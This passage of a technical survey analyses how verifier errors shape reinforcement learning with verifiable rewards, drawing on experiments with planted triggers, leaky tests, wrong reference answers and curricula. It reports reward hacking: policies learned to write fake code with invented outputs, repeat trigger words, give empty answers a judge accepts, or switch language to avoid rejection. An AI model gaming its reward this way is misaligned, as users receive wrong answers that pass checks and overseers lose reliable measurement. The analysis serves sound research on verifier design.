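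The other studies are too imprecise to test this reading. Early in Xu and colleagues' training, 65% of groups contained at least one right output, which implies an average solve rate of at least 12%. The rate could be far higher if the policy solved some problems nearly every time. Plesner and colleagues' Qwen3 8B started at a reward of 0.487, near the point where the reading predicts no difference between the two kinds of error. But that reward includes partial credit and format penalties, and the judges' errors were not random.

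The two remaining experiments injected false positives and false negatives separately, but they differ in task and model size as well as in starting solve rate. Any of these differences could have reversed which kind of error does more harm. That solve rate is the cause remains a hypothesis, though a derivation supports it.

An average solve rate is also a rough guide, because the symmetry applies to each problem separately. If a policy always solves half of its problems and never solves the rest, its average is 50%, but only one kind of error can occur on each problem. The solve rate also changes during training, so false positives can do more harm early in a run and false negatives more harm later. Short runs would then tend to make false positives look worse, while long runs on easy problems would tend to make false negatives look worse.

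Rad and colleagues' set-up could settle the matter if the pair of runs at $J=0.3$ were repeated separately on hard and easy problems, with enough seeds to resolve a gap of one point. The hard problems would be those the untrained model solves less than a quarter of the time, and the easy ones those it solves more than three quarters of the time. If the reading is right, false positives should do more harm than false negatives on the hard problems and less harm on the easy ones. The same ordering in both groups would count against it.

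## Errors the policy can learn to trigger or avoid

Most real verifier errors are systematic rather than random. The verifier gives the same output the same verdict every time, so the errors don't cancel over many groups. False positives and false negatives can then lead to different final policies, as well as different learning speeds.

### The best attainable policy

If a verifier always gives the same verdict on the same output, a policy reaches the maximum pass rate of 1 on a problem by producing only outputs that the verifier accepts.

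If the verifier's only errors are false negatives, every output it accepts is correct, so a policy with a perfect pass rate also has a perfect solve rate. To reach a perfect pass rate, the verifier must accept at least one correct form of each answer, and the policy must sometimes produce that form. For example, if the verifier rejects 0.5 but accepts 1/2, the policy can still get full reward by writing the fraction.

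When a verifier makes false positives, some wrong outputs earn full reward. A policy that always gives the right answer then earns the same reward as one that always gives an accepted wrong answer, or one that mixes the two. The policy that training produces therefore depends on the initial policy and the updates it receives.

Under the earlier formula for the optimum with a KL penalty, all accepted outputs gain by the same factor, so the odds between any two of them stay the same as in the reference model, however strong the penalty is. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) uses this as its baseline, in which training only filters out rejected outputs. If an accepted wrong answer was twenty times as common as the right answer before training, it is still twenty times as common once every output passes.

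### How an accepted form grows

The path to that endpoint involves feedback. When the verifier passes a wrong output, the update makes the output more probable, the policy samples it more often, and the verifier passes it again. The replicator equation describes this in its simplest form:

$$\frac{d\pi_i}{dt}=\pi_i\,(\bar r_i-q),\qquad\text{so}\qquad \pi_i(t)\propto\pi_i(0)\,e^{\bar r_i t}.$$

Here $\pi_i$ is the probability of form $i$, $\bar r_i$ is its chance of passing and $q$ is the policy's pass rate. Rad and colleagues show that this is the small-step limit of an update with a KL penalty for moving away from the current policy.

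The table follows four versions of a problem on which the policy mostly gives wrong answers that the verifier rejects. One unit of time is how long it takes a form that always passes to become about 2.7 times as likely while passes are still rare.

| Forms that matter at the start | Initial $J$ | Solve rate at $t=0$ | $t=6$ | $t=12$ | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right 2%, always passes | 1 | 2% | 89% | over 99.9% | 100% |
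| Right 0.1% passes, another right form at 1.9% never does | 0.05 | 2% | 30% | 99.4% | 100% |
| Right 0.1% and a wrong form at 2%, both always pass | 0.98 | 0.1% | 4.3% | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| The same, but the right form fails 10% of the time | 0.88 | 0.1% | 2.4% | 1.5% | 0% |

In the second row, the verifier rejects 95% of correct outputs, but the policy still becomes fully correct. It takes about three time units ($\ln 20$) longer because the accepted correct form starts at one-twentieth of the total.

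In the third row, $J$ starts at a nearly perfect 0.98, but the policy still learns to give mostly wrong answers. The wrong form starts at 2% of outputs and the right one at 0.1%. Both grow at the same rate, so the wrong form ends up as $2/2.1$, or about 95%, of the outputs. As the rejected wrong answers disappear, the accepted one makes up more and more of the remaining wrong outputs, so $\alpha$ rises towards 1 and $J$ falls to 0.

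In the last row, the verifier also rejects right answers at random with probability $\beta=0.1$. The odds of the wrong form against the right one then grow at rate $\beta$, the difference between their chances of passing. The right form gains probability until the pass rate reaches $1-\beta$, or 90%, and then loses it, so the solve rate falls while the pass rate keeps rising. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) treats this combination as the signature of reward hacking and characterizes when gradient flow produces it.

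An ordinary gradient step makes the imbalance worse. For two accepted outputs on a problem, Li and colleagues give the change in their log-odds as proportional to $(\pi_1-\pi_2)(1-q)$, so the more common one pulls ahead. The 95% in the third row is therefore a lower bound under the plain gradient, and the wrong form's share approaches 100% in the limit. The delay in the second row also lengthens, because a form's logit moves in proportion to its probability, and the accepted right form starts out moving about nineteen times more slowly than the common one would have. A form with probability 0.1% appears in only about one in 125 groups of eight, so the run can easily end before the delay is over.

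### Triggers planted in an arithmetic verifier

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira and colleagues planted errors of this kind in an exact verifier. The models computed sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, taken from Reasoning Gym, a library that generates reasoning problems automatically. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B with DAPO for 500 steps, with 64 new problems per step and four outputs per problem. They set the difficulty so that both models began near a 20% solve rate and reached about 90% when trained on correct verdicts.

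Some of the planted errors were random flips, and the others depended on the output. One verifier rejected right answers if the output contained the mark that opens a displayed formula, and another rejected them if the mark was missing. Others accepted any answer close to the right one, or any output containing a chosen word. After training, Egashira and colleagues tested each model on 500 new problems.

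| Verifier error | Solve rate, Qwen | Solve rate, OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| No errors | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Random, passes 50% of wrong outputs | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Random, rejects 50% of right outputs | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right outputs with a displayed formula | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Rejects right outputs without one | 85.1% | 84.6% |
| Passes answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
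| Passes outputs containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Passes outputs containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Egashira and colleagues sort the results into delay, plateau and collapse. Random errors and formatting-based rejections delayed learning, though OLMo still finished nine points short when the verifier required a displayed formula. Accepting near misses or "Certainly" led to a plateau, with the solve rate rising and then stopping well below that of clean training. Accepting "python" made the solve rate collapse to almost zero.

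The two random rows also compare the error types at equal $J$, here 0.5. OLMo lost 13.5 points with false negatives and 6.1 with false positives, whereas Qwen lost 1.5 and 3.4. Both models spent much of training above a 50% solve rate, where the earlier calculation predicts that false negatives do more harm. OLMo's results fit that prediction but Qwen's do not, although Qwen's two losses are close.

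Training with near misses plateaued because the model learned to give answers close to the correct one, and by about step 50 the verifier was passing nearly every wrong answer. When all four outputs in a group pass, every advantage is zero, and learning stops.

The position of the accepted range mattered as well as its size. Egashira and colleagues halved the range of accepted wrong answers, keeping only the part above or only the part below the right answer. Training went worse than with the symmetric range, especially for OLMo, even though the verifier made strictly fewer errors. They suggest that a one-sided range systematically pushes the model towards overestimates or underestimates.

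The same patterns appeared with Dr. GRPO, which does not divide by the standard deviation, so the large weight on a lone pass does not cause the collapse here. They also appeared across three random seeds and in a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model.

### Why "python" and "Certainly" end so differently

When the trigger was "Certainly", the models started with that word and then did mostly correct arithmetic. When it was "python", they wrote Python-like code that was never run and made up its output. For the sum above, one made-up output was −33.054, while the correct answer is 79.637.

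The replicator example cannot produce this collapse, because if right answers always pass, their share of the outputs on a problem never falls. But in that example, training can directly raise the probability of the right answer. In the arithmetic task, each training step uses new problems, so the policy has to learn a method that gives right answers in general, and it commits to a method early in the output, before doing the arithmetic.

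Suppose working step by step gives the right answer with probability $c$, while writing code almost never does but always passes the verifier. The log-odds of writing code then grow at rate $1-c$. At the start $c$ is about 0.2, so code has a large advantage. That advantage shrinks only if step-by-step work improves, and the policy gets less practice at it as code takes over. A response can include "Certainly" and still do the arithmetic, so accepting the word mostly removes the incentive to improve further. The Qwen model trained with "Certainly" solved 90.0% of the problems at least once in 16 attempts, compared with 91.0% after clean training and 4.0% for the model trained with "python".

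This race also explains the results when the verifier made the planted error only some of the time. If the verifier accepts code with probability $w$, the policy shifts toward code only while $c$ is below $w$. At $w=0.8$, the "python" runs no longer collapsed fully, and Qwen's solve rate began to fall but recovered after about step 100. At $w=0.5$, the models did not exploit the error, and training was only slightly slower than with a perfect verifier.

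Egashira and colleagues compared such triggers by their conditional advantage, which is the average advantage, computed with the exact verifier, of the outputs that contain the trigger. A positive value means that outputs with the trigger tend to be better than the rest of their group. They trained OLMo once for each of about 60 three-word phrases that each appeared in 5% to 15% of the untrained model's outputs. Four of the runs showed the pattern.

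| Phrase that always passes | Share of outputs before training | Conditional advantage | Final solve rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

The phrases with a positive conditional advantage spread along with the correct working that contained them, and training reached a plateau. Of the phrases with a negative conditional advantage, the rarer ones died out before they could do damage, and the more common ones caused a collapse. With "reason step by", the model learned to repeat its instructions over and over without answering.

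Gupta and Joshi attribute the failure of the 50% trigger to its conditional advantage being too low. This can't be right, since conditional advantage depends only on which outputs are correct and which contain the trigger, and neither changes with how often the verifier makes the error. A simpler explanation is that the trigger earned less reward on average.

A trigger also has to occur before training can reinforce it. Egashira and colleagues repeated the experiment with an instruction-trained Qwen model. It never wrote "python", so its training with that trigger looked like a clean run. With "Certainly" it did worse than the base models, perhaps because it already gave many correct answers without the word, so using the word had little connection with being right. A verifier that accepted wrong outputs of a certain length was harder to exploit. The false-positive rate mostly stayed below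 30% and training was only delayed, except when the accepted range was near 300 tokens, about the length the model's outputs reached anyway.

These triggers are artificial, but models have found similar ones in real verifiers. Gupta and Joshi report a run with a language model as judge in which 94% of outputs became the words "Thought Process:". In another experiment, on mathematics problems, five of ten seeds collapsed, mostly to empty answers that the judge accepted. Like "python", both outputs get past the verifier on any problem.

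### Learning to avoid a rejection

The most extreme false negatives in Egashira and colleagues' experiments came from a verifier that rejected every correct answer written in English. At first it rejected nearly all correct outputs, so $J$ was close to zero. Training started slowly, but both models learned to get their correct answers accepted and then improved. Qwen switched to Chinese, and OLMo inserted repeated English words that made the language detector misclassify the text.

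So false negatives also affect what the policy learns. The policy learned to avoid whatever the verifier rejected, and the new habit was useless to anyone who wanted an answer in English. Accuracy dropped only slightly because the habit did not affect the arithmetic and the policy could find a form of the right answer that the verifier accepted. If the verifier rejects every right answer in some subject, no such form exists, and the policy learns nothing about that subject.

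The two kinds of error can also interact. Egashira and colleagues combined the rejection of English with the "Certainly" trigger and gave rejection priority. This only delayed Qwen's learning, because writing in Chinese kept it from using the English word. OLMo collapsed completely under the same verifier.

### Natural false positives in leaky tests

In a preregistered study, Zhang looked for the same damage from naturally occurring verifier errors and mostly did not find it. Zhang trained two versions of each model on the same 250 MBPP tasks for 400 steps, with groups of eight, five random seeds and no KL penalty. Rewards came from the original, leaky tests for one version and from the much larger set of extra tests for the other. Zhang then scored both versions with extra tests on 292 held-out tasks.

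The leaky tests raised the main model's average training reward by 8.37 points. On the held-out tasks, the model trained with the stricter tests was only 0.20 points ahead, and the upper confidence bound on that gap was 0.75 points. Zhang had decided in advance that a gap of up to 1.5 points would count as harmless. The design could not detect real gaps much smaller than 1.5 points, and it covers only models with up to 1.5 billion parameters.

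The policy did receive reward for false positives. In 12% to 14% of the groups with at least one pass, depending on the model, every pass was false, so all the positive weight in those groups went to programs that failed the extra tests. False positives were concentrated on tasks that could be identified before training. Zhang drew 16 programs per task from the untrained model and measured what share of the passing programs failed the extra tests. On the tasks where this audit found false positives, 45.9% of the programs rewarded during training were false positives, compared with 2.1% on the other tasks.

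The filter argument explains why that share did not grow. The leaky tests reward wrong and right programs equally, so training makes both more likely without changing their ratio. Zhang's other evidence also indicates that training selected errors the models already made and did not teach a new one. False positives were at their long-run level in the first steps, and untrained models already produced the same wrong results on most of the worst tasks. On the task with the most persistent false positives, the 55 programs that Zhang confirmed as wrong were all different.

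The policy did earn reward from leaky tests, so Gupta and Joshi go too far in placing them among the errors that a policy cannot exploit. Leaky tests differ from "python" in what the policy could learn from the reward. A wrong program for one MBPP task is useless on the next, whereas writing fake code earned full marks on every arithmetic problem. On held-out tasks where the audit found a leak, the stricter tests led by 1.60 points in one model family and the leaky tests led by 1.39 points in another, so there is no consistent sign of damage there. However, held-out tasks cannot show whether the model has settled on a wrong program for a single training task.

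### How many problems accept the same wrong answer

Li and colleagues tested this difference directly. They trained a transformer with about 100,000 parameters to multiply single digits. With only 64 problems and 100 possible two-digit answers, they could compute the probability of every answer exactly. For each problem, the verifier accepted the right answer and one wrong answer. In some runs, each problem had its own accepted wrong answer. In others, groups of problems shared one, and in the extreme case all 64 did. The false-positive rate was the same in every run.

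Before training, about 13% of accepted answers were wrong, averaged over problems. After training, 2.5% were wrong and the solve rate was 97.4% when each problem had its own accepted wrong answer. When all the problems shared one, 16% were wrong and the solve rate was 84.0%. Sharing the wrong answer made almost no difference when Li and colleagues gave each problem separate parameters.

When the verifier accepts a wrong answer on one problem, the update raises that answer's probability, but when it rejects the same answer on another problem, the baseline gives the answer a negative advantage and the update lowers its probability. Because the problems share parameters, these effects add up across the training set. Under simplifying assumptions, Li and colleagues show that the shared part of the update raises the wrong answer's probability relative to the right one's when the fraction of problems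 on which the verifier accepts it exceeds the policy's pass rate. This fraction gives more weight to problems where the policy often gives that answer. As the pass rate rises during training, an error can become more common at first and less common later. If a trigger works on every problem, its fraction exceeds the pass rate until every response passes.

With a fully shared wrong answer, the final false share ranged from 2% to 56% across the ten seeds. Five runs ended below the starting level of about 13% and five above it. When the learning rate was three times as high, the false share rose in all ten seeds, by 60 points on average. At still higher learning rates, even an error confined to one problem grew. Sharing raised the final false share at every learning rate at which training converged, but whether an error ends above or below its starting level depends on the learning rate. The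 model is very different from a language model writing a long solution, but it gives a plausible reason why the arithmetic models collapsed and Zhang's coding models did not.

### Wrong reference answers

A wrong reference answer can cause both errors, since only outputs that repeat the mistake can pass. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) calls a wrong reference active if the policy can produce it and inactive if it cannot. An inactive one causes only false negatives, so the problem yields no reward. With an active one, the verifier rewards the wrong answer and never the right one. Under the replicator equation, the probability of that wrong answer then rises to 100% on that problem.

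*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) studied errors the policy can learn to trigger or avoid. Earlier work had trained models on supposedly wrong references and found little damage. Zhu and Kang found that 16.4% of those references were actually right. One verifier had wrongly rejected them, usually because a problem had several valid answers or the answer was in a different notation. After removing these cases, they had 12,769 problems whose references were Qwen2.5-Math-7B's own mistakes, and they trained the same model on them using GRPO with groups of 16.

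After training on only wrong references, the model scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than after training on correct ones, and 10.0 and 8.5 points lower on two sets of competition problems. The average drop in score across the benchmarks grew steadily from 1.5 points with 10% wrong references to 9.8 points with 100%. During training, the average reward was 149% higher than with correct references. The model already tended to give these wrong answers, so it had little to learn to match them. Zhu and Kang call this a confirmation bias loop.

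A nine-point loss is large, but much smaller than the per-problem theory suggests, since $J$ is negative on each of these problems and training should drive the solve rate to zero. Yet on new problems the trained model did about as well as the untrained one, or slightly better, with a single attempt, and up to 6.1 points worse with several. Li and colleagues' result suggests that this is because the wrong answer to one problem is usually of no use on another, so the model can learn thousands of wrong answers without learning to be wrong in general.

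References that the model would almost never produce did more damage, which the distinction between active and inactive errors does not predict. When Zhu and Kang replaced the references with random integers from 1 to 1,000, accuracy fell 6.7 to 27.8 points below the untrained model's, and they stopped training early. Few outputs match a random integer, and those that do match by luck. A single passing output in a group of 16 gets a weight of 3.87, so these lucky matches may have dominated the updates, though Zhu and Kang did not test this.

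The amount of wrong data a model tolerates varies a good deal. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) replaced a share of the references with the model's most frequent wrong answer. With up to 30% replaced, test performance stayed close to that of clean training in most settings. Qwen tolerated 70% on mathematics and science problems, but both Qwen and Llama deteriorated at 50% on graph problems. The conflict with Zhu and Kang's result is smaller than it seems, because their loss at 10% was only 1.5 points, which could easily count as "close".

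Zhu and Kang also tested errors that people had made. They took a random sample of 600 training examples from BIRD, a widely used dataset for translating questions into database queries, found errors in 372 and corrected them by hand. Across five base models with 32 to 685 billion parameters, training on the original examples gave accuracy 5.7 to 12.1 points lower than training on the corrected ones. They measured accuracy on a separately corrected test set, so errors in the benchmark are unlikely to explain the gap. But each wrong query in the training data makes the verifier reject right outputs and accept some wrong ones, and the experiment doesn't show how much of the loss came from each.

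## Hard problems and the curricula built on them

A wrong reference answer misleads a policy on a single problem. A verifier with correct references can do similar damage on hard problems, where the policy produces so few correct outputs that even rare false positives outnumber them. Many training recipes choose problems by the policy's pass rate, so they depend on how likely a passing output is to be correct at each level of difficulty.

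### What a pass is worth

The precision of a verifier on a problem, the share of passed outputs that are right, is

$$\text{precision}=\frac{p(1-\beta)}{p(1-\beta)+(1-p)\alpha}.$$

The formula is easier to read as odds:

$$\frac{\text{precision}}{1-\text{precision}}=\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\beta}{\alpha}.$$

If a policy solves a problem with probability $p$, the odds that an output is correct are $p/(1-p)$ before verification. A pass multiplies these odds by $(1-\beta)/\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the verifier's false positive rate and $\beta$ is its false negative rate. With no false negatives, this multiplier is 100 at a 1% false positive rate and 20 at 5%. It does not depend on $p$, so when $p$ is very low, an output that passes can still be more likely wrong than right.

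| Solve rate $p$ | $\alpha=0.01$, $\beta=0$ | $\alpha=0.05$, $\beta=0$ | $\alpha=0.01$, $\beta=0.5$ | $\alpha=0.05$, $\beta=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99.0% | 95.2% | 98.0% | 90.9% |
| 0.1 | 91.7% | 69.0% | 84.7% | 52.6% |
| 0.01 | 50.3% | 16.8% | 33.6% | 9.2% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Right and wrong passes are equally common when $p(1-\beta)=(1-p)\alpha$, which gives the break-even solve rate

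$$p^*=\frac{\alpha}{1-\beta+\alpha}.$$

For the four columns, this is 1.0%, 4.8%, 2.0% and 9.1%.

Below the break-even point, most passes are false, but training does not necessarily make the policy worse. With random errors and positive $J$, the false passes cancel on average and only make the update noisier. The break-even point matters more when errors are systematic. Suppose all the false passes go to one wrong answer that the verifier always accepts. Below the break-even point, that answer is more common than the right one, and the plain gradient widens the gap, as in the earlier example of a wrong form at 2% and a right one at 0.1%.

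If the verifier's errors are random, a group's only pass is as likely to be correct as any other pass. At a solve rate of 1% and a false-positive rate of 5%, five out of six lone passes are wrong, and GRPO gives each of them a weight of 2.65 in a group of eight.

### False passes on never-solved problems

If the policy never solves a problem, a group of $G$ outputs contains at least one false pass with probability $1-(1-\alpha)^G$. The last column shows how often a group contains a correct output on a problem that the policy solves once in 1,000 attempts.

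| Group size | At least one false pass, $\alpha=0.01$ | At least one false pass, $\alpha=0.05$ | At least one right output, $p=0.001$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 7.7% | 34% | 0.8% |
| 16 | 15% | 56% | 1.6% |
| 64 | 47% | 96% | 6.2% |

A larger group is more likely to contain a rare right output, but it doesn't improve precision. Going from 8 outputs to 64 makes at least one right output about eight times as likely and, when $\alpha=0.01$, at least one false pass about six times as likely. Precision stays at 9% for any group size because the expected numbers of right and false passes grow in proportion.

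Some verifiers have error rates well above 1% or 5%. If its errors were independent, the language-model judge that passed 33.6% of wrong answers on MATH-500 would pass at least one output in 96% of all-wrong groups of eight. The rule-based checker with no false positives would pass no outputs in these groups. Budianu and Bejar checked the formula on recorded outputs from their arithmetic puzzle. With 10% of verdicts flipped and groups of 16, the formula predicts at least one false pass on 81% of the problems with no right output, and they observed this on 80%.

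Problems that a model fails on every sampled attempt are common. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) trains on 5,584 MATH problems, and the untrained policy failed all eight attempts on 823 of them. *Unlocking the Unsolvable* (2026) found that Qwen3-1.7B failed all 64 attempts on 147 of 2,000 competition problems.

These counts do not identify impossible problems. A policy that solves a problem 31% of the time has a 5% chance of failing eight times in a row, and one that solves it 4.6% of the time has the same chance of failing 64 times in a row. False positives distort the counts in the other direction. At a false-positive rate of 1%, nearly half of the problems the policy never solves would get at least one pass in 64 attempts and drop off the list of unsolved problems.

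### Selecting problems by pass rate

Groups in which every output fails take as much computation as any other and give GRPO nothing to learn from. *VeriGate* (2026) points out that the penalty for drifting from the reference model still acts on these groups, so the policy can get worse at hard problems. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) compared two variants of GRPO at several checkpoints and found a correlation of −0.86 between the share of all-fail problems and relative performance. This does not show that all-fail problems slow training, because a model that improves for any reason will have fewer of them. They do waste computation, however, and curricula use several rules to avoid this.

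The simplest approach is to drop groups whose outputs all fail. DAPO does this during training, and *LILO* (Foster, Sims and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta also filtered out problems with zero advantage when training Llama 4. Another approach favours problems with middling pass rates. *ExGRPO* (2025) samples problems with a bell-shaped probability centred on 50% accuracy, which did better than centring it elsewhere or choosing at random.

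Foster and colleagues score each problem by the variance of its verdicts, which they call learnability. For a perfect verifier this is $p(1-p)$, but in practice the training code can only estimate $q(1-q)$. Their method, LILO, draws four times as many problems as it needs, samples eight attempts at each, and trains on the quarter with the highest scores. On mathematics problems with models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, LILO raised final test accuracy by 1.6 to 2.7 points in five settings. It also reached the ordinary run's best accuracy in 1.5 to 3.3 times fewer steps.

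The justification is a theorem that the improvement from one gradient step is at most proportional to the learnability. This rules out large gains on problems with low learnability but does not guarantee gains on problems with high learnability. With an imperfect verifier, the bound applies to the pass rate instead of the solve rate.

The table below applies all three rules to four problems. On the first three problems, the verifier passes 5% of wrong outputs at random and never rejects a right one. The fourth is mis-keyed, meaning its stored reference answer is wrong, and the policy gives that wrong answer 40% of the time.

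| Problem | Pass rate $q$ | Group of eight is mixed | Two to six passes in eight | Score $q(1-q)$ | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved half of the time | 52.5% | 99% | 93% | 0.249 | 95% |
| Solved 1% of the time | 6.0% | 39% | 7.8% | 0.056 | 17% |
| Never solved | 5.0% | 34% | 5.7% | 0.048 | 0% |
| Mis-keyed | 40% | 98% | 89% | 0.240 | 0% |

All three rules treat the mis-keyed problem almost the same as the best one. Its pass rate is near one half because the policy often makes the same mistake as the reference. Zhu and Kang's wrong references were the model's own mistakes, so a curriculum that prefers medium difficulty would probably have selected many of them.

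The never-solved problem does worse under every rule, but no rule reliably excludes it. When a training run drops all-fail groups, the only never-solved problems left are those with a false pass. Suppose half of the problems in a dataset are solved 50% of the time and the other half never. With groups of eight and a 5% false positive rate, the never-solved half supplies 25% of the mixed groups, and every pass in that 25% is false. Sampling more groups to replace the all-fail ones fills the batch but leaves the 25% unchanged.

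Requiring two passes instead of one cuts the chance of admitting the never-solved problem from 34% to 5.7%. But the stricter rule would also reject 94% of problems with a 5% solve rate under a perfect verifier, because their correct solutions produce the same pass rate as the never-solved problem's false positives.

Pass rates could separate very hard problems from impossible ones, but only with an impractical number of attempts. With 5% false positives, a problem the policy solves 1% of the time has a pass rate of 5.95%, while an impossible one has a pass rate of 5%. That difference equals two standard errors only after about 2,100 attempts.

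The learnability score has a further weakness, which follows from splitting the variance of the verdict:

$$q(1-q)=J^2p(1-p)+\alpha(1-\alpha)(1-p)+\beta(1-\beta)p.$$

Only the first term comes from differences between right and wrong outputs. The other two come from the verifier's randomness, and they raise the score without giving the policy anything to learn. The first term is 16% of the score on the problem solved 1% of the time, and zero on the problem that is never solved. Foster and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness with the example of a question that asks how a coin just landed. The policy passes half the time, so the score is as high as possible, but there is nothing to learn.

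LILO selects only the problems with the highest scores, so a never-solved problem that gets random false passes is rarely chosen while plenty of medium-difficulty problems remain. Late in training on GSM8K, when training accuracy was near 95%, Foster and colleagues had trouble finding high-scoring problems and had to double the pool of candidates. Impossible problems and problems with wrong answer keys are most likely to enter the batch at this stage, because the policy has mastered most of the others.

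Other sampling schemes favour hard problems more strongly. As Foster and colleagues describe, the reasoning model Kimi k1.5 was trained on problems sampled in proportion to $1-\hat p$, where $\hat p$ is the measured pass rate. An unsolvable problem therefore gets close to the highest possible weight.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation works in the same direction. *Restoring the Sweet Spot* (2026) shows that the absolute advantages in a group add up to $2G\sqrt{q(1-q)}$, where $q$ is the group's own pass rate. Without the divisor, the sum is proportional to $q(1-q)$. At a pass rate of 5%, the sum is 44% of its maximum with the divisor and 19% without it.

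Problems that a curriculum labels unlearnable still take part in training. In *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026), a study of how reliable difficulty labels are, such problems produced a mixed group of eight, with both passes and failures, on 2.14 training steps per run, compared with 5.26 for easy problems. GRPO scales advantages by $1/\sigma$, which averaged 2.84 in those groups. It is 3.02 for a lone pass and 2.31 for two passes, so roughly three quarters or more of the groups must have had a single output that differed from the rest, presumably a lone pass. The study did not store the outputs, so no one can check how many of those passes were correct.

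### False negatives on hard problems

Verifiers also tend to make the opposite error on hard problems. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested 15 language models as judges of each other's answers in mathematics, general knowledge and logical reasoning, without showing the judges a reference answer. They measured each problem's difficulty by how often the 15 models solved it, with 64 attempts each, and sorted the problems into quartiles by difficulty.

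The judges accepted a smaller share of right answers as problems got harder, but the rate at which they rejected wrong answers showed no clear trend. Gupta and Joshi report that the false-negative rate in this study was 49.0% in the hardest quartile and 0.6% in the easiest. A judge often solves the problem itself and compares its answer with the one it is judging, so it rejects right answers when its own solution is wrong. In 39.1% of the false negatives on hard problems, the judge's reasoning contained such a mistake.

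If the policy solves a problem 2% of the time and the verifier is perfect, about 15% of groups of eight attempts contain a pass. If the verifier rejects 49% of right answers, only 8% do. Doubling the group size to 16 brings the share back to 15%, so when a verifier's only errors are random false negatives, more computation can make up for them.

The judges' balanced accuracy, the average of the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected, equals $(1+J)/2$. On hard mathematics problems, which the models solved 10% to 30% of the time, balanced accuracy levelled off at about 0.65 even for the most capable judges, so $J\approx0.3$. On hard logical-reasoning problems it was below 0.5, so $J$ was negative. Training a policy on those problems with such a judge would move it away from the right answers, and a larger judge would not help.

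*Calibrated Decision Rewards* trained a policy for 50 steps on only the 1,758 MATH problems that the untrained model solved at most three times in eight. The reward came from a 27-billion-parameter judge that did not see the answer. This reward gives GRPO a signal even when all eight answers are wrong. It had matched the answer key on the full training set, but it was weaker than the key on the hard problems. This is consistent with the judge becoming less reliable as problems get harder, but the test was short.

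The most direct evidence on verifier errors by difficulty comes from software tasks. In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) audited SWE-Gym, a collection of real GitHub issues in which hidden tests decide whether a model's fix earns the reward. Two language models rated every assertion in the tests that a fix must turn from failing to passing. An agent then wrote and ran an alternative fix that followed the issue, and a suspected false negative counted only if the tests rejected that fix. The tests rejected reasonable fixes on 55% of the 2,001 tasks judged, for example because a test called a private function that the issue never mentions.

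A 9-billion-parameter model attempted each task eight times before training. Of the tasks it never solved, 74% had a test that rejected correct fixes, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved. With labels that human annotators had made for another study, the figures were 61% and 21%. The first pair of figures depends on a model's judgement of which fixes are reasonable, which can be wrong. Two of the researchers reviewed 45 flagged assertions without seeing the model's verdicts and agreed with it on 33, including all eight from never-solved tasks but only 25 of the 37 from the others. Correcting the verdicts would therefore probably widen the gap between the two groups.

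So most of the tasks that looked too hard had faulty tests. A curriculum that keeps sampling them in case the model eventually solves them would waste most of those attempts.

The audit also found false positives, but they were not concentrated on hard tasks. Of 1,854 different passing fixes, 26.1% were wrong by a strict rule that required a program exposing the fault. The share was between 19% and 36% at every pass count from one to eight. If $\alpha$ were the same on every task, the share should be far higher on tasks that the model rarely solves. For a quarter of the passes to be false, about 3% of the wrong fixes must pass on a task with one pass in eight, and about 64% on a task with seven passes in eight, assuming that no correct fix fails. The difference probably arises because lenient tests accept many fixes and so make a task look easy. The table of precisions above is for a verifier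 with the same error rates on every problem, so it makes easy problems look safer than they are with real test suites.

Zhang and colleagues then trained the model with GRPO on three sets of 512 tasks, using groups of eight and three seeds. One set came from the original collection, one contained audited tasks of the same difficulty, and one replaced the original set's never-solved tasks with ones the model sometimes solved. The model trained on the audited set scored 2.4 points higher than the one trained on the original set on held-out tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 2.7 points higher on SWE-bench Pro, two standard software-repair benchmarks. Replacing the never-solved tasks gave no gain.

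GRPO gets a gradient only from mixed groups, which contain both passes and failures. Flawed tasks that the model never solved made up 11% of the groups, but those groups almost never contained a pass, so dropping them changed little. Flawed tasks that it sometimes solved supplied a fifth of the mixed groups with or without the filter. On these tasks, the tests reject some correct fixes and pass others, depending on details the issue leaves open, and GRPO then makes the rejected correct fixes less likely.

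A further set added new tests to the audited tasks. These caught a quarter of the known false positives but did not detectably change the held-out scores. Because three quarters of the false positives remained, the result does not show that false positives are harmless, but it agrees with Zhang's finding on MBPP that natural false positives in unit tests did little damage to held-out accuracy.

### Choosing problems when the verifier makes mistakes

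These results favour checking the verifier's verdicts. With 5% false positives, checking the passes makes it possible to tell a problem with a 1% solve rate from an impossible one in about 340 attempts instead of 2,100. At that solve rate, 340 attempts produce about 20 passes. Since 17% of passes are right, 20 passes include at least one right output 97% of the time. The check can be a stronger verifier, a larger set of tests or a person, as long as its errors differ from those of the training verifier.

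An audit of this kind should group problems into bands by pass rate and check some passes in each, since precision on the whole dataset mostly reflects the easy problems. If none of 100 checked passes in a band is false, the share of false passes in that band is probably below 3%. Collecting 100 passes takes more attempts on harder problems, about 5,000 at a pass rate of 2%.

A band average can also hide a few bad problems. Zhang audited MBPP before training and scored each task for leakiness. The scores had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the false positives each task later produced, and 0.79 with difficulty held constant, so sorting tasks by difficulty would not have found the leaky ones. Gupta and Joshi report that repairing the 18 worst test suites removes about half of the false positives.

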